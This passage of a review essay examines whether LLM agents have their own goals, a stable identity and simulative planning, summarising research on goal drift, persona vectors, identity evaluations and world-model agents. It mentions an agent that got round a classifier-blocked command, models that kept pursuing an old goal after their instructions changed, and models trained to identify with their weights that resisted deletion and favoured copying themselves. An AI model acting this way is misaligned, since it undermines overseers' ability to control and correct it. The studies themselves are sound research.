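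When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" sharply reduced drift. In a harder test, agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already held.

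To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. Filling the context with examples of nonsensical replies produced more drift, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this second finding were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

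*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the different versions of the experiment.

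In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from making a profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The old instruction was gone, but the context still contained a record of 15 profitable quarters, which the models followed. Letting Sonnet reason at length before acting largely fixed the problem.

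Xing, Deng and Hou could cite these results as evidence that a goal supplied in text is fragile, and the results do show that an agent may act on a different goal from the one in its prompt. But the newer models kept to such a goal under direct pressure, even though it reached them in the same way. The difference came from the weights and the wording of the prompt. It also matters whether a goal built in by training would be any steadier.

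### Preferences from training

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that nobody had put in a prompt. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome x a utility that varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices using

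P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better the fit, the more coherent the preferences. Coherence rose with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing: GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

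Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in LLMs in a meaningful sense. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such values work as goals. They found equally coherent preferences in seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others.

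Blind judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred work done after an explicit plea to do well in 76.8% of comparisons. However, the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained them to reject, than when the prompt mentioned no cause. Training can therefore give a model values that affect its work, but those values can't be reliably identified from its rankings in forced choices.

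The rankings also shift with the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, placing the same questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between questionnaires and strategic games. Models put more weight on their partner's payoff and the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. Choices that look more like action may be a better guide to behavior. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty predicted what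 models went on to do much better than their stated preferences did.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that goals belong to a system when they are inside it. Mazeika and colleagues could read the utilities from the models' internal activations, so in that sense these preferences are about as internal as anything in an LLM can be. Yet in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, while a sentence in the prompt had a large effect.

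### Agency as rigidity, independence and persistence

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision from one task to another.
- **Independent operation** is how far it can proceed without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
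- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal past obstacles, changing its strategy when the first one fails.

Boddy and Joseph propose training probes to read each dimension of agency from a model's activations, then adding a correction to those activations to turn that dimension up or down. Regulators could use such "agency sliders" to cap the agency of systems in sensitive jobs. They have not yet validated the method and present it as a starting point.

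The overnight agent would probably score well on independence and persistence, since it worked alone for hours and found a way round the blocked command. Its goal came from someone else, but that wouldn't lower its score. Persistence would need careful measurement, though, because the models that kept seeking profit after their instructions changed were persistent, but nobody would call that better agency. Rigidity has a similar problem, because a person who revises her preferences after thinking them over is less rigid than one who never thinks about them.

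### Whose goal is it?

People's goals come from outside them, since nobody chooses to be born wanting food or company. The simplest complaint about the overnight agent, that its goal came from outside, would therefore also mean that no human being has goals of her own. *Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post about designing autonomous agents, traces adult ambitions back to a few inborn motives such as attachment and exploration. On this account, an infant wants the caregiver close by but has no interest in love or approval, and adults' long-range, abstract goals somehow develop from there. Evolution provided the motives, and upbringing shaped what grew from them.

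Employment is an even closer parallel. The developer's manager may well have assigned her the logout bug after an angry customer reported it, and she is still an agent when she fixes it. One explanation is that she adopts the assigned goal because it serves goals she already has, such as keeping her job. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes this as the major principle in earlier research on how artificial agents take on goals: an agent adopts a new goal only if it believes the goal will serve others it already has. This chain of goals eventually leads back to drives that nobody adopted.

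Training may give an LLM agent a motive to adopt new goals, much as the risk of losing a job does for an employee. While designing their experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to the models' trained tendency to be helpful, harmless and honest. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds influenced the models more than a blunt demand did. We would expect this if models adopt new goals through dispositions they already have, but it was an informal observation, not a controlled comparison.

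Parents set out to make their children honest, but we don't usually say that a well-raised adult's honesty belongs to her parents. So these dispositions may still belong to the AI system even though engineers, unlike evolution, choose them on purpose.

A better reply to the objection appeals to an agent's attitude toward a goal rather than the goal's origin. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who craves a drug and wishes that the craving would not move him to act. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he has not made his own. Another addict might identify with the same craving, which for Frankfurt means wanting it to be the desire that guides what he does. An employee can likewise identify with an assigned aim or merely go along with it.

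Mazeika and colleagues found something a little like a preference about one's own preferences. They asked models to rank futures in which the models' preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences. But this result comes from the same kind of forced choice that failed to motivate the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study, and Mazeika and colleagues don't take it as evidence that current models actively resist change. Frankfurt's account also faces a difficulty that Gary Watson raised in 1975. A desire about a desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person as a whole wants. The difficulty is worse for a model, since training could instil the endorsement of a goal as easily as the goal itself.

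Even if Frankfurt is right, his condition is too strong for agency in general. He called creatures without such higher-order wants "wantons", a group that included all non-human animals and very young children. A cat stalking a bird is a wanton, but it is clearly acting. Identification explains what it takes to be a person or free, and an LLM agent could lack it and still be an agent in the way a cat is.

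Peter Kahl accepts that engineers can call autonomous systems "agentic", but argues that the kind of agency relevant to responsibility and authority requires more. A system that works to externally specified standards may optimise well without having set those standards itself. For Kahl, a real agent has to preserve a single source of evaluative authority across futures that pull in incompatible directions, and planning presupposes this unity without creating it.

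If authorship means inventing one's own standards, it is too much to ask of people. A nurse follows clinical rules that other people wrote and is responsible for what she does under them. Her authorship seems to depend on being able to question a rule, and to refuse to follow it if it would harm a patient. The overnight agent has part of this ability, since models refuse some requests. It can also form new aims as it works. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* treats this as the mark of an agent, which starts with goals it was born or built with and develops further goals of its own while pursuing them. But the overnight agent couldn't decide that the logouts were the wrong thing to work on.

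If a developer let an AI system rewrite its goal, the system would need some basis for doing so. Many of the agents in Menon and colleagues' experiments did change their goals, but only because they had inherited a weaker model's trades and continued in the same direction. An employee can similarly drift into her colleagues' aims, but a year later she can ask whether she still wants them, as long as she has values that haven't changed too.

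## Identity and what persists over time

An employee who looks back on an assigned aim after a year needs some values and memories that have lasted the year. An agent's identity provides this continuity by connecting its commitments, its description of itself and its past actions. After the classifier blocked the overnight agent's command at two in the morning, the agent needed a record of the refusal at three, or it might have requested the same command again. The note about server time also has to be kept for the next night, or the agent will have to rediscover the fact.

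### Three sources of identity

Current agents get their identity from a persona in the prompt, stored memory and a character trained into the weights. Removing one of these shows what it contributed to the agent's identity.

A persona is text in the prompt, such as "You are a careful senior engineer". If the text is removed, the model returns to its default manner. A persona can also fade while it is still in the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that models slipped out of prompted personas within a few turns as their attention to the system prompt weakened.

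*Autoreflection* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a community-built agent framework that keeps its agents' identity, memory and personality in editable text files and lets any LLM run the agents. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) measured how much a file of this kind contributes. They wrote profiles for fictional agents, giving each a name, a predecessor, a mission, a ranking of values and rules about who could change the profile. In early development runs, models scored 11.3% on an identity test without the profile and 94.0% with it.

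The main test combined 16 profiles with three versions of GPT-5.6, giving 48 pairings. When the researchers asked directly, the model named its predecessor in all 48. When they asked for four sentences on who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator, it named its predecessor once and gave its own name 14 times. In a follow-up with eight profiles, explicitly asking for each item raised the number of self-descriptions that included the agent's name, its predecessor and its form of address from none to seven. A model can therefore omit a fact from its self-description even when it can state that fact if asked directly.

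Acting on the profile is harder still. On tests of whether the model's choices followed the values and habits in its profile, the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 56%, 57% and 80% with the same eight profiles. Behaviour varied with the weights, so anyone who replaces the model in an OpenClaw agent should expect its behaviour to change too. The exact scores depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra produced these, and Claude Opus 5 marked the same answers and gave overall scores 12.5 points lower on average.

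### An identity that evolves

A scaffold can already provide some of the evolving identity that *Critique of Agent Model* proposes for GIC. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation for studying how agents change over long runs, each agent has two written profiles of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One profile never changes, while the other starts as a copy that the model can revise during reflection. The scaffold triggers reflection once the agent has built up enough important new memories.

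Like the overnight agent's notes, this identity is stored outside the model but is largely under the agent's control. GIC could also change its own parameters, which could alter its habits as well as its descriptions. This difference matters if models often fail to act on their written values, as Zhao and Zhao found. But *MicroVerse* keeps the original profile next to the current one, so anyone can see how much the agent has changed. Engineers could keep a copy of GIC's old weights, but two sets of weights are much harder to compare than two pages of text.

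As with goals, the fact that someone else wrote the first profile is a weak objection. *Autoreflection* cites a view common in developmental psychology since Vygotsky, that the human "I" also starts outside the child. Adults name children, address them and hold them accountable as selves before they have developed a self.

### Can scaffolding make an identity stable?

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop treating language model agents as normal agents, because scaffolding cannot give them a reliably stable identity. They say something must meet four conditions to count as an agent. An observer must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings and from other agents (identifiability). It must remain the same thing during a single run (continuity) and from one run to the next (persistence). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

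Four features of LLMs threaten these conditions. LLMs are stateless, so an agent can keep a promise only if the scaffold puts it back into the context. They are stochastic (the model samples its output), so the same bug report can lead to different repairs on two runs. They are sensitive to wording, so a small change in the instructions can produce a large change in behaviour. They also deal with everything through language. The overnight agent encounters only text about the database, so misleading text can change its understanding of the situation.

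Perrier and Bennett argue that scaffolding reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. A memory store is just more context, and the model can contradict what it reads there. Tools leave a log that helps an observer identify the agent, but the model still chooses its tools by sampling, and its choices are still sensitive to wording. They suspect that making such a system more rigid unavoidably makes it less versatile.

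A model's statelessness does not show that the whole system lacks a lasting identity. The model keeps nothing between calls, but the system of model, scaffold and notes file does. Perrier and Bennett reply that this persistence comes from whoever curates the text and is not a property of the LLM. Yet they accept that a corporation persists through stable legal practices, which are not a property of any one employee, and a scaffold that loads the same files every morning is also a stable practice.

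Randomness and sensitivity to wording are matters of degree, and people have them too. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists however others describe her, whereas the prompt that describes an LLM agent partly determines what that agent is. This difference is real, but they concede that how much harm it does is largely an empirical question.

### Measuring an agent's identity

Five months later, in *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) turned the four conditions into scores between 0 and 1 and added a fifth score for recovery. They ran five experiments, each built around one score, and reported all five scores for each experiment.

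| Score | What it measures | Experiments with a score of 1, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Share of fresh starts in which the agent's account of itself matches the assigned one | 0 |
| Continuity | Share of questions about earlier steps that the agent answers correctly | 3 |
| Consistency | Share of pairs of answers to reworded questions that agree | 4 |
| Persistence | How little the agent's account of itself and its goals changes between sessions | 3 |
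| Recovery | How far corrections bring the agent back after a misleading prompt | 1 |

All the remaining scores were 0. For identifiability, the formula is

I = max over r of (1/N) Σ_j 1[ d(I_j, r) ≤ δ ],

where I_j is what the agent says about itself on the j-th of N fresh starts, r is an acceptable description, and d is the distance in meaning between two texts. The bracket counts 1 when the distance is within the threshold δ. If 8 answers out of 10 are close enough to the same description, the score is 0.8.

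Recovery after k corrections is

R_k = max(0, 1 − d(S_k, S_ref) / (d(S_drift, S_ref) + ε)).

S_ref is the agent's original answer, S_drift is its answer after the misleading prompt, and S_k is its answer after the corrections. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If the misleading prompt moves the agent 0.4 away from its original answer and the corrections bring it back to 0.1 away, the agent scores 0.75.

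The persistence formula has a flaw:

P = (1/(D−1)) Σ_t max(0, 1 − d(F_t, F_{t+1}) / (max d(F_i, F_j) + ε)).

F_t is the agent's account of itself in session t, and D is the number of sessions. The formula divides each change between neighbouring sessions by the largest change between any two sessions. The persistence experiment's design has only two sessions, so the only change is also the largest, and even a slight difference between the two accounts gives a score close to 0.

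GPT-4o mini was the agent throughout. In the recovery experiment, it played a "Data Privacy Guardian" that was told to extract all users' email addresses for a marketing campaign and then received a weak or strong correction. After each identity test, the agent filled in a multi-stage plan and chose tools for each stage, while another model inserted irrelevant text.

The agent scored 0 on identifiability every time because what it said did not match its assigned name and role closely enough. Perrier and Bennett note that a less strict measure might detect some identity. GPT-5.6 gave its assigned name whenever Zhao and Zhao asked for it directly, so newer models may not have this trouble. The recovery results conflict. The score table lists 0 for the experiment that tested recovery, but according to the discussion, strong corrections restored the agent.

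The planning results are more useful for deciding how much identity an agent needs. At least in this one small model, agents that failed to identify themselves still planned well when they had tools. In the persistence experiment, agents scored perfectly on persistence with or without a system for retrieving notes, but they planned worse with it. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the relationship between identity and planning is not straightforward.

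### Character in the weights

Other researchers have looked for identity inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers can use these vectors to monitor or steer a trait and to detect when further training has shifted it. However, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training* that Chen and colleagues found that general ability fell as steering got stronger.

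Lu and colleagues then looked for chatbots' default character, the helpful Assistant. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

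In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their trained Assistant character while helping with code but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. How close they were to it depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on how close they had been before. The trained character is therefore a default that the context can override.

To hold a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for its position on the axis:

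h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (with length 1) and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. Above 5 it changes nothing. The method cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. None of the three models was a frontier model or reasoned before answering, and the method assumes that a character lies along a straight line. Engineers impose the cap while the model runs, so part of this stability comes from outside the weights.

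Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malevolent ones, directly into three small models. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts in that character, and they trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. They then trained it on 12,000 texts it had written in character, which were reflections on itself or conversations with a copy of itself.

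The researchers next told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models with a persona only in the prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained one continued. A classifier that guessed the persona from the continuation reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models. Without training on self-produced texts, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

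A judge model also rated the trained characters more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but in only 57% for Gemma, which is close to chance given the margin of error. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Maiya and colleagues warn that using models as judges may introduce bias.

Of the three sources, trained character is the most internal by location, though like the testing habit it is outside the agent's control.

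### One set of weights, two memories

Suppose on Monday the developer copies her coding agent, including its notes file, for a colleague. Both agents run on the same weights. Her agent promises not to change the login code without asking and records the promise. The colleague's agent spends the week on billing. On Friday the two agents still have the same manner and the same habit of running tests, but they give different answers when asked whether they may edit the login code.

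Perrier and Bennett find it unclear whether agents that share a model but have different memory stores are distinct agents or different views of one system. Such agents could be hard to tell apart from outside. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user asking an agent called Mara where she found the best matcha near the Kamo River when she lived in Japan. A model that has only Mara's public profile will readily describe a tea shop in Kyoto, whatever her history contains, and the colleague's agent could invent a promise just as easily.

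If the agent is the weights, there is only one agent, and it both has and hasn't made the promise. It is also the agent in every other session running on that model. If the agent is the running instance, the one that made the promise on Monday no longer exists on Tuesday, and its successor has only read about the promise. If the agent is the whole system, including its memory, there are two agents with the same character, and each has made the promises in its own history. The developer would probably describe them in this last way.

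The whole-system answer is hard to apply when parts are replaced. If she switches to a new model on Wednesday and keeps the notes, her agent still has its promise but may have lost its testing habit. If someone swaps the two notes files on Thursday night, the agents have arguably changed places, because nothing else distinguished them.

*The Agent in the Mirror*, by Cagle and Shannon (an AI persona that runs on Claude), connects copied agents to a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's case, surgeons transplant the halves of one person's brain into two bodies, and both of the resulting people have an equal claim to be the original. Parfit concluded that what matters is how far memories and other mental states continue and connect, and that there need be no further fact about which person is the original. For the coding agents, this means that both copies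 fully continue the original on Monday, and by Friday they share a past but have separate commitments.

The developer can then choose the unit that suits her purpose. To correct a bad testing habit permanently, engineers have to change the weights, which will affect both agents. To find out what altered the database at two in the morning, she needs the log of a single run. Before relying on a promise, she needs to know which notes the agent will load.

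A researcher can't settle what persists over time by asking the model, because engineers can train its answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to take "I" as referring to their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version described what "I" was and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or intentions. Before training, the models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training, the figure was 70% for models that identified with their weights, 80% for those that identified with their goal, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running instance.

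The training also changed what the models chose. Those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Yet they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the untrained models. Their approval rate for making an extra copy of themselves, which had no benefit for the task, rose from 15% to 53%. These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model could actually copy anything, but the results suggest that building in an identity can bring preferences that nobody intended.

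### How much unity an action needs

Foster requires an agent to be persistent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a weaker requirement, because its unit of agency is an organised episode of behaviour in which actions serve an aim, keep within constraints and allow for revision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) reports a definition by Bommarito and colleagues with six properties: a goal, perception, action, iteration, adaptation and a stopping condition. A system could have all six properties even if it ceased to exist when it stopped.

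If the developer deletes the notes file in the morning, the agent loses what it would have carried into the next night, but it has still repaired the bug. If the scaffold had instead wiped the context after every step, leaving only her request, the model would have had no record of the failing tests or its own edits, and would have started the job again each time. Each command might have been sensible, but together they would not have repaired the bug. The goal, the record of progress and any limits on the work have to last as long as the action does.

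Some actions last much longer than a night. An agent that promises not to touch the login code has to keep the promise for as long as it stands, and moving a company to a new database could take months and hundreds of sessions. An agent can't carry out such actions unless it persists from one run to the next. Cagle and Shannon say that an LLM can be an agent within a session but not between sessions, though OpenClaw's stored files and scheduled wake-ups already provide some continuity between sessions.

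Xing, Deng and Hou's premise that a genuine agent has an identity is therefore more plausible in a weaker form, in which an agent needs only as much identity as its longest task requires. The overnight repair required an identity that lasted one night. A longer commitment can be stored in a file if the scaffold loads it and the model acts on it. The GPT-5.6 models acted on such commitments only some of the time.

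## Decision-making by predicting consequences

A promise not to touch the login code rules out some actions, but the agent still has to choose among the rest. The overnight agent chose each command as part of its ordinary written reasoning. Xing, Deng and Hou want an agent to use simulative reasoning instead, predicting the results of several candidate actions and taking the one with the best predicted result. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing and colleagues give the example of a man who sees a woman crying. He could offer help at once, hoping to stop her tears. Or he could decide after imagining several outcomes, including one in which she keeps crying but is grateful and one in which he ends up exhausted.

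### From an estimate to an action

Applied to the logout bug, simulative reasoning has five steps:

1. The agent estimates the current state. It can't observe everything on the server, so it forms a belief from the logs and the code, such as "some sessions end early, probably because of an expiry check".
2. It proposes actions. It might patch the check at once, or first reproduce the bug, which means triggering it on purpose to see the cause.
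3. A world model predicts what each action would lead to.
4. A critic scores the predicted outcomes against the goal.
5. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

In their 2026 paper on self-regulated planning, Deng and colleagues write the ideal version of this procedure as

π*_f(ŝ_t, g) = arg max over a′_t, …, a′_{T′−1} of Σ_{ŝ_{t+1}, …, ŝ_{T′}} [ Σ_{k=t}^{T′−1} γ_k r(ŝ_k, g) + γ_{T′} V^g_{π,f}(ŝ_{T′}) ] × Π_{j=t}^{T′−1} p_f(ŝ_{j+1} | ŝ_j, a′_j).

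The symbols are:

- ŝ_t is the belief state, the agent's estimate of the world at time t.
- g is the goal.
- a′_j is the action proposed for step j. The prime distinguishes it from an action the agent really takes.
- T′ is the planning horizon, the point where the simulation stops.
- f is the world model, and p_f(ŝ_{j+1} | ŝ_j, a′_j) is the probability it gives to the next state after a proposed action.
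- r(ŝ_k, g) is the reward, a number for how well a state serves the goal.
- γ_k is a weight that shrinks towards zero for rewards further in the future.
- V^g_{π,f}(ŝ_{T′}) is the value of the last simulated state, an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent carries on from there with its policy π.
- π*_f is the best policy according to the world model f.

The product at the end is the probability of one imagined future, and the square bracket is how good that future would be. The agent multiplies the two for each future a plan could lead to, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. Real tasks have too many plans and futures to do this exactly, so practical systems compare a few candidates.

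Suppose a successful repair is worth 10, a failed one is worth −4, and there is no discount. The world model predicts that patching at once will succeed half the time, so this plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Reproducing the bug takes time and money worth 1, but the model predicts that a patch will then succeed 80% of the time. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) − 1 = 6.2, so the agent reproduces the bug first.

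If the true success rate after reproducing the bug is only 50%, the second plan is worth 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The agent should have patched at once, and its planning led it to the worse option. The two plans break even at a success rate of about 57%, so the prediction of 80% could be 20 points too high and the second plan would still be better. A world model needs to be more accurate when the options are closer in value.

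Deng and colleagues state that adding a world model to any policy gives a combined policy that is no worse than the original, and better whenever simulation finds an improvement, provided that the world model is "reasonably accurate". They leave the proof to a separate paper.

Errors can also build up over a long task. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) observes that a language agent's false beliefs about its environment can persist and influence its later decisions. If the overnight agent wrongly believed that it had restarted the server, it might misread every later test. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) used tasks whose true state was known at every step. Under some settings, one more step made almost no difference to the agents, but near a critical boundary it caused a sudden collapse. The agents' beliefs about the world became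 wrong before their actions became invalid, so they were choosing sensible actions for a situation that no longer existed.

### What a world model should predict

Xing and colleagues argue in *Critiques of World Models* that the purpose of a world model is to be a "sandbox for reasoning and thought-experiment". By this standard, a system that generates realistic video from a prompt is not a world model, because it produces one fixed sequence and can't show what would have happened after a different action.

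Other researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it has been applied to many things, including predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The paper also points out that a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A world model for the logout bug would need to predict when sessions expire, but not what colour the login page is.

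How to leave out the irrelevant detail is disputed. Researchers at Meta developed joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which predict a compressed numerical description of the next observation and never reconstruct the observation itself. Training reduces the gap between the predicted description and the actual one:

L_latent = E ‖ f(h(o), a) − h(o′) ‖.

Here o is the current observation, o′ is the next one, and h is the encoder that compresses them. Xing and colleagues point out that a model can minimize this objective without learning anything. If h gives every observation the same description c, and f always predicts c, the loss is zero. To prevent this, JEPA systems add terms that Xing and colleagues consider hard to tune. They prefer to add a decoder that turns the prediction back into an observation, and to compare that observation with o′. A model that always predicts the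 same thing then has a loss above zero if the data contains two different outcomes.

Xing and colleagues also defend using language, alongside continuous signals, to make predictions. They prove that long enough descriptions in a fixed vocabulary can distinguish any two bounded sets of sensor readings that differ by more than a chosen amount. An LLM can therefore serve as a world model for tasks that text describes well, such as using a website, and the group's experiments with web agents rely on this.

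### Planning run by a scaffold

*SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a web-browsing agent that follows the five steps. The researchers have since renamed the architecture SiRA. Its five modules are all the same LLM, GPT-4o, with different prompts. At every step, the encoder summarises the web page in words. The policy produces 20 proposals, such as "select the 'Cheapest' tab", and the software merges those that amount to the same thing. The world model predicts the next page summary for each remaining proposal, and the critic judges how much progress each proposal would bring, repeating the judgement 20 times to reduce random variation. The actor turns the highest-rated proposal into a click on a particular button. The agent simulates only one step ahead, though a step such as "explore the website" can cover several clicks.

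The main comparison was with a version of the system that skipped simulation and acted on the policy's first proposal. The second was with BrowsingAgent, an open-source web agent.

| Tasks | BrowsingAgent | SiRA, first proposal | SiRA, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 flight searches with 3 to 8 requirements | 0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| 100 questions that need several websites | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
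| 100 chores on simulated websites | 12% | 19% | 23% |

Deng, Hou and colleagues summarise these results on the *SiRA* web page as up to 124% higher task completion. That figure comes from the flight searches, where completion rose from 14.4% without simulation to 32.2% with it. The rise from BrowsingAgent's 0% is a less useful measure of simulation's effect, because BrowsingAgent ended 93.3% of those runs with action errors, and SiRA almost eliminated such errors even without simulation. With simulation, the share of flight searches that failed because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44.4% to 18.9%.

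Simulation gave a smaller advantage on the questions and the chores. The percentages for the questions measure the share of individual facts that the agent got right. It answered only 4 of the 100 questions completely correctly with simulation and 3 without. On the chores, it completed four more tasks with simulation than without.

The agents also differed in more than whether they simulated outcomes. The simulating agent considered up to 20 options and scored them repeatedly, while the other acted on its first idea. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having alternatives and a critic to score them, and the predictions may add less than the totals suggest. A fairer test would give both agents 20 options and have the critic score one agent's options without simulated outcomes.

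Deng and colleagues reply in part with results for o1 and o3-mini, early reasoning models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. When used as planners inside SiRA, they completed only 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight searches. The group concludes on its project page that more internal computation doesn't replace explicit simulation. But these tests date from November 2024 to February 2025, and AI models have changed a lot since. Even at the time, the simulating agent did worse on the multi-website questions with newer versions of GPT-4o, possibly because those versions responded differently to the same prompts.

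SiRA is awkward evidence for Xing, Deng and Hou. Hand-written code makes the agent simulate at every step and sets both the number of proposals it compares and the rule for choosing among their scores. They would call this an engineered workflow, so SiRA's gains support simulative reasoning as a way to make decisions but also show that a scaffold can supply it.

Many other systems have the same structure, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls "propose–simulate–score". One of the survey's examples, WebDreamer, prompts an LLM to predict the result of each candidate action on a website. These predictions help less as the agent looks further ahead.

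### A simulator offered as a tool

A designer can also give an agent a world model and let the agent decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did this with nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. At each turn the agent chose an action and whether to carry it out in the real environment or in the world model. A simulated action left the real environment unchanged, and its result went into the agent's context marked as hypothetical.

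Four of the tasks required action: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through a building, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. For these the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The overnight agent similarly tried the blocked command on a copy of the customer data.

Perfect foresight mostly failed to help. With access to the simulator, six of the nine models did worse on average, one did the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%, so a simulator can help a model that uses it well. In a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator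 was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it.

When Qian and colleagues instructed agents to simulate every action before taking it, performance fell further. They also found that runs with more simulator calls were more likely to fail. Hard tasks could explain both the calls and the failures, but the records show agents looping, replanning after each simulation without making progress. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess and seldom to compare several possibilities.

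This may explain why simulation helped SiRA and hurt these agents, although SiRA's world model was only a prompted LLM. SiRA's code makes the agent generate alternatives, predict a result for each and act on the one that scores highest. Qian and colleagues' forced condition required the agent to run a simulation but let it decide how to use the result. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but an accurate prediction is clearly not enough to improve a decision. The arg max in the planning equation guarantees that better predictions lead to a better choice, but there is no such guarantee when an agent reads a prediction as one more piece of text.

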